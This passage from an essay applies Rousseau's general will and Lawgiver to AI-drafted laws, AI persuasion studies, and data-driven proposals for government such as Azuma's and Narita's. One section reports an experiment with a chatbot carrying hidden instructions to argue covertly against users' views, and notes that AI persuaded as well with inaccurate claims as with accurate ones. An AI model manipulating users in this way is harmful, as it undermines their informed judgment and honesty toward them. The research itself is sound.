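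Data about the claims cannot show which threshold is better, because that depends on how much intrusion the community will accept to save money. Whoever chooses the threshold decides this for every claimant, so the decision is as general as a law in Rousseau's sense, but it does not come from the people.

Rousseau allows a government to "regulate its internal policy as it pleases" (III.5). Officials have always had to decide which files to open first, so this freedom covers a score that only sets that order. But if a family's payments stop as soon as its score passes a threshold, the score determines what the family receives. A system also determines who receives housing if a law promises it to those in greatest need and the system decides how much weight to give a child relative to an illness. Its weights then define "need", which the law left undefined.

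Human officials fill gaps in the law too. Ferejohn (2024), in *Tuck's Democracy*, asks how an immigration law enacted by the people would constrain the officials who interpret and enforce it. The gaps matter more with AI, because one caseworker's habits affect only her own files, while the system's threshold for flagging cases affects every file in the country. Retraining the system can also change who gets flagged without anyone having decided to change it, and citizens who do not know about the change cannot have consented to it by keeping silent.

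The people could vote on the trade-off itself. They might decide, for example, that officials may investigate no more than two honest families for every false claim they catch. Of the two thresholds above, only the higher would meet this limit. Finding a threshold that met it would then be execution, which a machine could do. But citizens could not vote on every such limit, so they would have to choose the most important and leave the rest to officials.

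John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that rule by algorithm threatens the legitimacy of public decisions even when the algorithm decides well. He models the argument on Estlund's case against rule by experts, which holds that knowing better than other people does not by itself give anyone authority over them. Danaher thinks people must be able to take part in public decisions and understand the reasons for them, and that complex algorithms make both harder. Society could resist such systems, but it would lose their benefits. It could also try to accommodate them, for instance by having humans review their decisions, but he doubts the reviewers could keep up.

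Danaher asks for more participation than Rousseau, who never wanted citizens to help carry out the laws. They are closer on the need for citizens to understand decisions, because citizens who cannot find out why a claim was rejected cannot judge whether officials followed the law.

Henrik Skaug Sætra takes a more favourable view in *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argues that objections about participation and accountability do not rule out government by AI, as long as humans choose society's fundamental goals and keep the means of control. This resembles Rousseau's division between sovereign and government, but goals are much vaguer than laws. If a people voted only to reduce poverty, the AI would still have to make what Rousseau would call a law when it decided who should pay.

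Sorota doubts that even a perfectly transparent system would be enough, because "a decision explained is still a decision imposed". Citizens also need a way to challenge the decision. Officials in Rousseau's State impose decisions too, but the people have voted on the rules behind them. A family that loses its allowance under such a rule can argue that the system misapplied the rule. If the system produced the rule itself, the family can show that the rule is unfair, but it cannot appeal to a law that it helped make.

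## The Lawgiver, and laws drafted by AI

A family could appeal to a machine-written rule if the people had voted for it. Rousseau allows an outsider to write a people's laws, and in II.6 and II.7 he argues that a new people needs one. He calls this founder the Lawgiver ("legislator" in Cole's translation). The Lawgiver drafts the laws but has no right to enact them.

### Why a people needs help

Rousseau thinks those who obey the laws should be their authors, but he needs the Lawgiver because a system of laws is hard to design, and a crowd will not produce one by "a sudden inspiration" (II.6). The people always wants its own good but often fails to see what that is. Individuals see what would be good for everyone and reject it.

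In the village with the well, each villager may know that the well needs cleaning and still hope that the others will do it. A law that binds everyone deals with that problem. But all five may also want clean water without knowing that the cattle yard uphill is fouling it. Somebody has to tell them, and then draft a rule they can vote on.

In II.7, Rousseau says the ideal author of laws would be a superior intelligence that saw all the human passions without feeling any of them, and knew our nature thoroughly without sharing it. Its happiness would not depend on us, yet it would be willing to attend to ours. It would also be patient enough to work in one century and enjoy the result in the next. Human founders could not meet this standard, and Rousseau concludes that "it would take gods to give men laws". Readers today may think of an AI system, which can learn a great deal about human passions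 from what people have written.

The Lawgiver's work is also more drastic than drafting laws. He must feel capable of "changing human nature". He takes people who are each complete on their own and makes them parts of a larger whole, with abilities they can use only with one another's help. Rousseau compares him to the engineer who invents a machine, and the ruler to the mechanic who merely runs it. The comparison is uncomfortable in a book about self-government, because the citizens are parts of the machine.

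### An office with no power

Rousseau does not let the Lawgiver give orders, because someone with this much influence would be dangerous if he could. The Lawgiver sets up the republic but has no place in its constitution, and he belongs to neither the government nor the Sovereign. Rousseau reasons that no one should command both men and the laws, because such a person's laws would serve his passions and prolong his injustices.

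Lycurgus gave up the throne of Sparta before giving the city its laws. Most Greek cities asked foreigners to write theirs, and Rousseau says Geneva and many Italian republics later did the same. He does not explain the custom, but a foreigner belongs to none of the city's factions and can go home afterwards.

Rome gave supreme power to the decemvirs, the Lawgivers who wrote its first code of laws in the fifth century BC. Rousseau says that combining the two roles brought the city to the verge of destruction. The decemvirs told the Romans that nothing they proposed could become law without the people's consent, and invited them to "be yourselves the authors" of their laws. But they later forbade the assemblies whose consent they had asked for.

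### Persuasion and the gods

The people must approve the Lawgiver's draft in a free vote, but a people that needs a Lawgiver may not recognise a good law. Good laws demand sacrifices, and each person judges a plan by what it does for him. People learn to care about the common good by living under good institutions, so a new people would have to be "before law what they should become by means of law".

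Suppose a stranger proposes that villagers who have never shared any work take equal turns cleaning the well. After ten years of taking turns, they would trust one another and see the sense of the rule at once, but on the first day each of them suspects that the others will stay at home.

The Lawgiver has no power to force the people to accept his laws, and they are not ready to follow his reasons. Rousseau concludes that the Lawgiver needs another kind of authority, one capable of "persuading without convincing". This means winning people's agreement by whatever moves them, rather than by giving them reasons they can judge for themselves. Founders of nations have therefore credited their own wisdom to the gods, so that people would accept the laws of the State as they accept the laws of nature.

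Rousseau sees that a fraud could do the same. Anyone can carve stone tablets, bribe an oracle or train a bird to whisper in his ear. He replies that such tricks may gather a band of fools but will never found an empire, because only wisdom can hold a people together for long. As evidence he points to the laws of Moses and Muhammad, which had survived for many centuries. Waiting to see whether laws survive takes far too long to help the people who have to vote on them. Survival is not a good test of wisdom either, since an unjust code can last for centuries if the people it benefits are strong enough.

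A quicker test, from II.10, is the timing of a proposal, which Rousseau calls one of the surest ways to tell a Lawgiver from a tyrant. Usurpers wait for war, famine or panic to push through laws that the people would never accept when calm. Rousseau also thought that very few peoples were fit to receive laws, and in Europe he could name only the Corsicans. A Corsican officer later asked him to draft a constitution for the island, which he began but never finished.

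### Whether such a people makes its own laws

Suppose the stranger tells the villagers that a spirit lives in the well and will foul the water unless they take equal turns cleaning it. All five vote for the rule, which is a good one and applies to all of them. But they voted to please the spirit, and would have voted just as readily to excuse the stranger's friends if the stranger had said the spirit wanted that. Their vote mostly reflects their trust in the stranger, not their judgment of the rule.

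A people that will ratify anything its Lawgiver proposes still votes, but in practice it has agreed beforehand to want whatever he wants. This comes close to the promise to obey that Rousseau condemns in II.1. Such a people also lacks the adequate information that Rousseau asks for in II.3. Akerman (2013), in *Political Theology or Theological Politics*, asks what role the people has left if it is "constantly dependent on the lawgiver".

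Rousseau's best answer depends on time. A people can always change its laws, however good they are (II.12), and it confirms an old law by not repealing it. The villagers may begin taking turns out of fear, then come to trust one another and keep the rule even after they stop believing in the spirit. The rule is then their own law in a way it was not at first.

The Lawgiver also shapes the people who confirm his laws. Rousseau writes in II.12 that the great Lawgiver works "in secret" on morals, customs and public opinion, while seeming to deal only with particular rules. If he designed the citizens to approve of his laws, their approval is weaker evidence that the laws are good. It is still some evidence, because everyone grows up under some influence, yet people sometimes reject what their parents and teachers taught them.

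Political theorists disagree about how far the paradox extends. Bonnie Honig, in *Between Decision and Deliberation* (2007), denies that anyone can resolve, transcend or manage it. She thinks it recurs after a state is founded, because children and newcomers keep joining every people, so a democracy is always making laws with citizens whom those laws have yet to form. A democracy can never be certain that a would-be Lawgiver is not a charlatan, but it still has to decide. Honig is arguing partly against Jürgen Habermas and Seyla Benhabib, who hope that the right kind of public discussion can make decisions legitimate. People have to learn how to take part in that kind of discussion, so the same paradox arises again.

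William Connolly is more suspicious of the founder. In *The Ethos of Pluralization* (1995) he argues that a people can appear to have a single, pure general will only by concealing the violence and exclusion that went into forming it. On this reading, the Lawgiver is part of the concealment. Rousseau tells his readers that the founders' wisdom was their own, but the citizens have to believe that it came from the gods, so the arrangement might fail if they read II.7. A people that accepted Honig's account could read the chapter and carry on, because it would already know that nothing guarantees its Lawgivers.

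### What AI has drafted so far

An early case comes from Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil. In 2023 a city councillor, Ramiro Rosário, asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT to draft an ordinance to stop the city charging residents to replace stolen water meters. The Associated Press reported that he submitted the draft unchanged to the other 35 councillors, without telling them that ChatGPT had written it. The council passed it unanimously, and it took effect on 23 November. Rosário revealed its origin only afterwards. He said the council would not even have voted on it if he had told them earlier.

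Rousseau's founders credited the gods with their own work so that people would accept it, and Rosário put his own name to a machine's work for the same reason. Hiding the author mattered even though the councillors could judge the whole text on its merits, because people check a text differently depending on who wrote it. Lawmakers have since had good reason to want to know who wrote a draft.

Kitson (2026) reports in *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws* that the Parliament's staff increasingly come across amendments written by AI, some of which refer to laws that do not exist. An AI tool also gave one member incorrect legal advice, and legal experts needed two days to show that it was wrong. Staff have had to disclose their use of AI since 2024, but the members, who vote on the amendments, do not have to. The Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola,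 accepts that AI can help with drafting but says that members must remain personally responsible for their decisions.

In the United States House of Representatives, staff and outside groups draft bills with ChatGPT and Anthropic's model Claude, and lawyers in the Office of Legislative Counsel then correct them. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, cites a Politico report in which someone who had advised the office said its lawyers take longer to correct these bills than to write them from scratch. The office was already busy, preparing 30,494 bills in the Congress of 2023–24, nearly three times as many as members introduced. Since the Congress of 2019–20, the number of its lawyers has grown by 59 per cent, but their average experience has fallen by 22 per cent.

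ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI to draft an aviation rule. The department's general counsel wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft, which a White House office then reviews, in thirty days. He told colleagues, "We want good enough." At a demonstration, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. One employee took this to mean that the staff would become proofreaders.

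According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury has a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, and other agencies are developing tools to sort public comments on proposed rules. If one tool writes a rule and another sorts the objections to it, an official may approve the rule without any two people having debated it.

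On 14 April 2025 the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is to build a system that connects all federal and local laws with court rulings, official procedures and public services. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system will track how laws affect people and the economy and "regularly suggest updates" to those laws. The government expects it to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 per cent.

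The government was still developing the system in January 2026. UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026) quotes the Cabinet's secretary-general as saying that "responsibility and authority must always remain firmly human". Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* explains that, under a government white paper from the same month, AI would draft legislation within limits that people set, and people would review the drafts. The rulers of the seven emirates ratify federal laws, and the population does not vote on them.

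In all these places, people with legal authority enact the text, so AI has not acquired a right to make law. But citizens do not ratify the text in any of them, and Rousseau would have objected to that even without AI. AI changes how much the reviewers' approval is worth. If drafts take minutes to produce and days to check, reviewers will be tempted to approve texts they have not fully understood. Better models will cite fewer nonexistent laws, but a draft with no obvious mistakes also gives a tired reviewer less reason to look for choices he would have made differently.

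In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zamboni on Artificial Intelligence in Legislative Governance* (2026), the legal scholar Mauro Zamboni separates gathering, analysing and communicating knowledge for lawmakers from legislative judgment, which he ties to democratic authority. This resembles the division between the Lawgiver and the Sovereign. Drafting is hard to place in either category, because whoever turns knowledge into clauses has to decide who will pay and who will be exempt, and a reviewer can reverse those decisions only if he notices them.

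### A drafter that can also persuade

Rousseau's Lawgiver both writes the law and persuades the people to accept it. Researchers have now measured how well AI can do the persuading.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with a partner, who might be a person or an AI. A control group discussed a non-political topic. Compared with that group, ordinary people moved their partners' opinions by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3, and AI by about 13. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. Even after practising against the same AI, they remained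 4.1 points behind it.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

AI seems to have won by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. This looks much like persuading without convincing. Waldron argued that a voter convinced by someone else's argument is still judging for himself, but that is harder to believe of a voter who hears about 37 claims in a quarter of an hour and is largely unable to tell which are false.

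Five to ten months later, AI's effect on the participants who answered again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

These participants had signed up for a study and were discussing the policy because the researchers had asked them to. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The 3,160 American voters they recruited used a specially built chatbot for four weeks to get used to it, then for another eight. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the conversation naturally allowed it. The others used a version without those instructions, and some had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

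Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the open conversation would shift the result by about 21 percentage points and the covert argument by about 1, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and never with four in ten users, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Users who gave it more openings were no more persuaded. Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to go on using it. Velez and colleagues caution that a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive, which they did not try.

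Open persuasion matters more for ratification, because a drafter need not hide that it wants its law to pass. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 48 per cent of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to various human persuaders. Suppose that 55 out of 100 voters oppose a law, and AI talks to 12 of them the day before the vote. If it persuaded them at the same rate as in the experiments, about six would change sides, and the law would pass by 51 votes to 49. Most of the six might change back within the year, but the law would stay in force until the people repealed it. In a real campaign, some opponents would refuse to talk, and others would have heard from an AI on their own side.

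Rousseau wants the vote in order to find out whether the drafter's will agrees with the people's. If the drafter can produce that agreement through argument, without force, the vote is still free, but the people learn much less from a yes vote. When the same system has talked to all the voters, they are also less independent of one another, so the jury theorem gives less reason to trust the majority.

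Voters could recover some of what they lose by demanding to know who wrote the law and who is arguing for it, and by hearing its opponents at equal length. A second vote a year later would also help, since the effects of persuasion fade. A people that used AI could separate drafting laws from advocating for them, for the same reason that Rousseau separated drafting laws from the power to command.

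### Interests, departure and amendment

The superior intelligence of II.7 has no stake in the laws it writes, but the companies that make AI systems have a stake in the laws their systems draft. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because AI developers take an interest in it. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, chairs a non-profit that has studied it as a response to AI taking people's jobs. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its makers could gain influence by deciding which positions it will argue for. A government that instructs the system has interests too. The Transportation Department's general counsel spoke of "flooding the zone" with rules, which is far from the dispassion Rousseau required of the Lawgiver.

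Lycurgus also left Sparta. In Plutarch's biography, he made the Spartans swear to keep his laws until he came back from the oracle at Delphi, then starved himself to death so that he would never return. Rousseau could not accept the oath, because he denies that a people can bind itself for the future. But a founder who has gone cannot interpret his own laws or profit from them, while an AI system can remain in use after it has drafted the laws. If the system that drafted the rules for public housing also ranked the applicants, it would both draft the laws and hold power over people, as the decemvirs did.

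The Emirates' plan requires the AI system to stay in use after a law is passed. Officials would measure the effects of each new law against chosen targets and could then make "local adjustments" to it. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, expects the rules for businesses to change more often as a result. The people's silence may confirm an old law. But if a law changes every month, few citizens will have read either the last version or the new one, and their silence about the last version is no evidence that they consent to the new one.

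Constant amendment also undermines Rousseau's best answer to Akerman. The villagers made the stranger's rule their own by living under it for years and then deciding without him to keep it. If he had stayed and improved the rule every month, they would have had less reason to learn to judge it themselves, and might still be voting for it because they trusted him.

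## Reading the general will from data

Citizens' searches, purchases and posts record much of what they want, so a government need not guess what their silence means. Several writers have proposed basing policy on these records. The Japanese philosopher Hiroki Azuma went further and argued that the internet had made Rousseau's general will visible.

### Azuma's General Will 2.0

Azuma's *General Will 2.0* (2014) is the English edition of a book published in Japanese in 2011. It addresses people whom democratic politics bores or fails to reach. The Japan Times reports that the opening chapter describes "a dream about the society of the future" that Azuma had in 2009. In Urbanomic's *Politics and its Outside*, an excerpt from a later book, he explains that he read the general will as a device for people who dislike company, since it would let them form a society without socialising.

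Roth and Schäfer, in *Rousseau meets Azuma*, and Teraoka (2017), in *Towards the New Democratic Accessibility*, reconstruct his argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Azuma takes literally Rousseau's remark about informed citizens who do not communicate (II.3). People who discuss politics adjust their opinions to one another, and he thinks the general will is more accurate the more differences go into it.
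2. He also takes the arithmetic in that chapter literally. The will of all is a sum of plain quantities, but the general will is a sum of vectors, which have a direction, so two people who pull opposite ways cancel out. The result is an equilibrium between everyone's wishes.
3. An equilibrium can exist without anyone having thought of it. Azuma compares it to the unconscious as Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, described it: wishes that influence a person who does not know he has them. He suggests that "general desire" would be a better name than general will.
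4. People now leave traces of such wishes whenever they search, post or follow a link, and most of them forget having done so. Companies such as Google store and sort these traces. The resulting database is "general will 2.0", and software can display it.

Rousseau's ban on communication was probably aimed at deals between factions, not at conversation. In their criticism of Azuma, Roth and Schäfer add that the French word *communication* could mean having a connection with someone in Rousseau's day. A German translation of the passage uses *Verbindung*, "connection", while the Japanese translation uses a loanword, *komyunikēshon*, which suggests an exchange of messages.

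Azuma could drop the appeal to Rousseau and keep the proposal. But if Rousseau was worried about factions, the internet is an odd place to look for the general will. People online follow and copy one another and gather in groups, so a million posts from three fan communities may be closer to three opinions than to a million.

### What the database would do

Azuma first planned a democracy based entirely on these records, but he changed the plan while writing the book as a series of magazine essays over more than a year. In the final version, which he calls "unconscious democracy", officials deliberate in the ordinary way but make up for the narrowness of their discussion by consulting the database to see what the population wants. Their reasoning also limits how far the database determines decisions.

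His model was Niconico, a Japanese video site where viewers' comments run across the picture as it plays. Teraoka explains that the comments create a mood, which the people debating must take into account but need not obey. In the village with the well, records of who walked where might show that two households carry water every morning for a neighbour too old to fetch it, though nobody had mentioned this at a meeting. The villagers would still write the rota, but they would have to take her into account.

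Azuma would measure what people do and say online, and leave the decision to officials who have seen the result. He wants these officials to replace political parties and act as ministers in Rousseau's sense, without claiming to represent anyone. Rousseau would welcome the information, which he says citizens need. But Rousseau's ministers carry out laws that the people have made, whereas Azuma's would make the rules themselves after seeing a display of what the people desire, without anyone ratifying them.

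### How Azuma's view changed

Azuma said in a discussion published in 2019 that a general will measured in real time becomes unstable, because the people's opinion today differs from their opinion tomorrow (quoted in Sugitani 2023, a Japanese review of a book by the economist Yusuke Narita). Rousseau's laws at least stay in force until an assembly repeals them, whereas a government that followed a live measurement might repeal laws daily.

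Azuma returned to the general will in *Philosophy of Correctability*, published in Japanese in 2023. Its publisher dates the English edition November 2026. A community has correctability if it can revise its rules, and even its idea of what the rules were for, and still be the same community. Azuma draws here on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's notion of family resemblance, in which relatives can look alike without one feature common to them all. The book criticises what Azuma calls AI democracy, in which machines work out policy from data. Such a system treats a person as an example of a type. It may predict very well what people like her will do, but it gives her no way to reply that she is different or has changed her mind.

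On 18 September 2024, Azuma held a public discussion with Daisuke Katsura and Takahiro Anno, an engineer who wanted to bring such technology into politics (*Can democracy "really" be updated?*, 2024). In later posts, reproduced on Nishio's page on technology and the ambiguity of democracy, Azuma said that "democracy" and "deliberation" are too vague to give engineers a target. He thought this vagueness was part of the concepts and that no research would remove it, so technology could make it more obvious but could not improve democracy.

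Azuma had once wanted a database to capture what deliberation misses, but by March 2026 his main worry was about people who want no part in such systems. In *A Dialogue with Hiroki Azuma* (Tang and Azuma, 2026), a conversation with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, he recalled the narrator of Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*, who insists that two plus two makes five because everyone else is so sure that it makes four. Azuma said politics must have room for such people, and asked whether democracy can take in protest from outside the technological system.

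### Policy without elections

Narita kept the part of the plan that Azuma had given up. In a 2021 newspaper article, *The Future of Democracy*, he argued that democracies had grown more slowly than other countries since 2001, and that in 2020 they had suffered more deaths from COVID-19 and steeper recessions. He considered reforms such as tying politicians' re-election to economic growth, but doubted that politicians who had won under the existing rules would ever change them. In the last chapter of *Democracy in the 22nd Century* (2022), he proposed a democracy without elections.

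According to Sugitani, the scheme has two stages. Algorithms first use records of people's behaviour to work out what they want and which problems they care about most. The algorithms then choose the policies that the evidence suggests will achieve those goals. Nobody votes or deliberates. Politicians become mascots whose identity no longer matters, which is why the book's subtitle says they will turn into cats.

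Sugitani doubts that evidence can settle questions of value. His example is Article 9 of Japan's constitution, which renounces war. Whether to amend it depends on how people see the last war, what threats they expect and what kind of country they want. Polls often show the two sides nearly even, so a system that followed them could amend the article after one international crisis and restore it after the next. Sugitani also suggests that the slowness of elections, which Narita considers a flaw, may sometimes be an advantage.

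Even if Narita's figures are right, they are about results. A country might well grow faster under his algorithms or a very able king, but Rousseau would accept neither as its lawmaker.

### An agent for every voter

In *A bold idea to replace politicians*, a 2018 talk, the physicist César Hidalgo imagines a parliament with one software agent for each citizen. He starts from low turnout, which had fallen to 24 per cent in one mayoral election, and thinks people stay away because they are tired of politicians. Direct democracy would do without politicians, but few people have time to study every bill, so each agent would read the bills and predict how its owner would vote. Citizens would choose which data to give their agents, such as reading habits or answers to a questionnaire, and which algorithm learns from the data. They could let the agent vote alone or have it ask them first.

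Rousseau could not object to an agent that asks its owner before voting, since it is only an adviser. An agent that votes without asking is a deputy with a single constituent. It should agree with its owner far more often than a member of parliament does, but its vote is still a prediction. If it is right 95% of the time and parliament votes on 200 bills a year, it will cast about ten votes that its owner would have cast the other way, and the owner cannot tell which ones without reading the bills. If most citizens use the same company's algorithm, many of their agents may be wrong about the same bill.

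Unlike the English voter, Hidalgo's citizen can overrule her agent before any particular vote. If she often does, the agent's other votes look like choices she has allowed to stand. But she is in the same position as the English voter Rousseau described if she has not checked on the agent for seven years.

### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, made a more ambitious proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He suggested giving an AI much more intelligent than people the goal of working out what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up longer together and "were more the people we wished we were". In his example, someone who wants a diamond picks box A because she believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Her volition, in his sense, is for box B, even though she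 decided on A.

The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed, and it would need more agreement to do something than to refrain from it. Nobody would vote, and the programmers would write the first version of the procedure, though it could be replaced if people's extrapolated wishes favored another. Yudkowsky wanted to keep a few programmers from imposing their values on everyone and to give people less reason to fight over who built the AI. He later said the idea was too complicated for anyone's first attempt at such an AI.

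Of these proposals, Yudkowsky's comes closest to Rousseau's general will. It allows for a people that fails to see its own good, and its requirement that wishes agree resembles the search for a common interest. But in Rousseau, the Lawgiver is supposed to produce a people that has grown up longer together. Yudkowsky's AI would not have to wait for such a people, because it would take its instructions from the people that today's would become.

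The people who have to obey have not yet become the people whose wishes the AI extrapolates. In the case of the boxes this hardly matters, because a friend can tell the chooser where the diamond is, and she will change her mind. An AI could explain its proposed laws in the same way. If it has extrapolated correctly and can explain its reasons, the people will approve its proposal, so little is lost by holding a vote. If they still reject it, the extrapolation may be wrong. The hard case is a proposal whose reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky recognized this difficulty and used the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person who is supposed to have it. For Rousseau, even a good law at that distance would not be the people's own.

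### Whether the traces add up to a general will

Kim (2024), in *Political AI and the General Will of Rousseau*, takes both sides of this dispute. Kim holds that the general will is a moral standard that "cannot be found in the empirical world", and that no count of votes can establish it. Yet Kim also proposes that AI should form the general will from large collections of opinions, past policies and court rulings, because parties bargain and majorities neglect minorities, whereas a machine could be neutral. One example is ROBAMA, a program that can survey more than 5,000 opinions a day. Kim foresees AI legislators, but also says that citizens are free only if they take part in making the law, and that such a machine cannot be left to determine most people's lives, which leaves it unclear who would finally decide.

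Kim's safeguards, AI that can explain its conclusions and a body to supervise the data, would make the measurement more reliable. But if the general will is not an empirical fact, measuring empirical facts more reliably will not reveal it.

Azuma does think the general will is a fact, so his traces need to be evidence of that fact. Most of them record what individuals want for themselves, which is Rousseau's will of all. Azuma relies on opposing wants cancelling out to turn this into the general will. Suppose four households live side by side, a fifth lives a kilometre down the road, and each wants a new well at its own door. The opposing pulls cancel 200 metres from the four. Digging beside the four would minimise the total walking, while digging halfway, at 500 metres, would minimise the longest walk. Perfect data on where everyone lives and what everyone wants cannot show which of the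 three sites is fair.

Tang described a real choice of this kind from 2020, when the Taiwanese government distributed masks so that everyone would be the same distance from a supply, which it believed was fair. The opposition used the published data to show that ten kilometres was a ten-minute train ride in the city but could mean a three-hour wait for a bus in the countryside. The government adopted a new method within three days. The data had been available all along, but it was people who objected to the result who saw that distance was the wrong measure.

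Behaviour also shows only how people choose among options that already exist. The legal philosopher Takehiro Ohya, who calls Azuma's approach "database politics", accepts that what people do may reveal more than what they say. Customers tell fast-food chains that they want healthy dishes and then do not buy them. But Ohya notes that many Europeans opposed abolishing the death penalty and came to take its absence for granted afterwards. No record of their behaviour before abolition would have shown this. People want some things only after someone has proposed them and others have argued about them.

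The traces also don't record what people think is good for the State. In IV.1 Rousseau says that a man who sells his vote is at fault for "answering something different from what he is asked". The assembly asked whether the law was good for the State, and he replied that it was good for him. Someone who searches for cheap petrol is not at fault, because nobody asked her anything, but her search doesn't answer the assembly's question either. She may want cheap petrol and also think that the country should tax it.

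### Measuring and willing

Even a perfect measurement of the general will would not answer the deepest objection, which is that a people does not exercise its will when someone else calculates it. On the will reading of the general will, law is like marriage in that it exists only because people deliberately bring it about. A dating company may correctly predict that two of its customers will marry in June, but they are not married until they say so.

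This matters because a person can will against her own desires. A smoker who searches for cigarettes every day may vote to ban them because she knows she will buy them if they are on sale. Azuma's comparison with Freud makes this kind of will harder to capture. Freud held that the unconscious contains no "no", and Azuma found the same feature in Google's page ranking, as Teraoka explains. A link counts in a page's favour even if whoever made it was attacking the page. That may be a good way to find out what occupies people's minds, but it is a strange basis for legislation, because a sovereign people must at least be able to reject a law.

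Someone also has to decide when the measurement gives no clear answer. Anno now leads Team Mirai, a Japanese party that uses AI to interview voters but still stands for election. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Team Mirai and Democracy*, praise the party for making its tools in the open for anyone to use. When an interviewer asked Anno about the American attack on Iran, he said there was not yet enough information and suggested that everyone start thinking about it together. Critics attacked him for this, and Azuma, who found the answer honest, said a politician has to take a position even when the information is incomplete.

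Rousseau accepts silence as consent where the people is free to object, and a defender could argue that data traces count as tacit consent in the same way. But people cannot object to a use of their records that they do not know about, and once they know, they behave differently, which changes the records. Azuma told Tang that people already distort how they express themselves to make it easier for AI to process. If searches made law, campaigners would search for whatever they wanted enacted. Rousseau would prefer that the searches were deliberate, but counting them would be a very bad way to vote, because someone who spent all day online would have hundreds of votes and someone who rarely went online might have none.

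### What voting leaves out

The best reply is that elections are a bad measurement too. Wolff's imaginary campaign showed how little of a voter's opinion one choice can express. In Hidalgo's example, most eligible voters did not vote. Teraoka argues that even deliberation open to everyone excludes people who are unwilling to talk about politics, and that their lack of interest may not be their fault. Rousseau cannot fairly dismiss this reply, because the Genevans without a vote would all have left traces online if the internet had existed.

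The reply succeeds as a complaint about what governments know. Officials who looked only at election results would know less about the poor, the shy and the very busy than officials who also looked at how people live. Data can also show the needs of children and foreigners, who have to obey the law but cannot vote. Roth and Schäfer point out that the data has gaps too, since people with little money or education are less likely to be online, but a government could fill some of these gaps by asking people directly.

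The reply is a weaker argument for replacing the vote with data, because it treats voting only as a way of finding out what people want. A citizen who stays at home on election day can still vote next time, and candidates have to allow for that possibility. Under Narita's scheme she would not have that option. If she thought the algorithm had got her wishes wrong, she could only behave differently and hope that its results changed. Roth and Schäfer also ask whether anyone has the right to treat what people say to their friends as a political statement without consulting them. Someone who avoids politics may want the government to know less about him.

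Replacing the vote would also give power to whoever holds the records. Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, warns that automated systems controlled by a few large companies already threaten collective decisions. Roth and Schäfer note that people have to decide which data to use and how to display them, and that secret services, marketing departments and populists would all have an interest in the result. Very few citizens could check how a company had weighted their searches, whereas rival parties can send observers to a paper ballot count.

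## Experiments that compute a group's preferences

Most plans for reading a people's will from data have never been carried out, but since 2023 researchers have built smaller systems and tested them on people. Some of these systems write statements for a group to endorse, and others predict how each citizen would vote. Governments and parties have also used software to sort large numbers of public comments.

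### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built a system that writes a shared statement for people who disagree. They called it the Habermas Machine, because Habermas had proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in five steps:

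1. Each member privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best.
4. The members rank the drafts they are shown and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The machine writes revised statements, and the members rank those too.

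Predicted votes therefore decide which drafts the members see, while their real votes decide among those drafts.

In 75 of the groups, one member acted as a human mediator, who had some training and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. That is a small lead over amateurs, but the machine took seconds rather than minutes.

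The discussions also left groups less divided. The majority's lead over the minority grew by about eight percentage points on average (a four-to-one split is a lead of 60 points). In one set of groups, the share with everyone on the same side rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups that only read one another's opinions, without a mediator's statement, did not move closer together.

Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the machine's statements left out minority views. On average, 29 per cent of a divided group held the minority view, which had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent after the criticisms. Members' own opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

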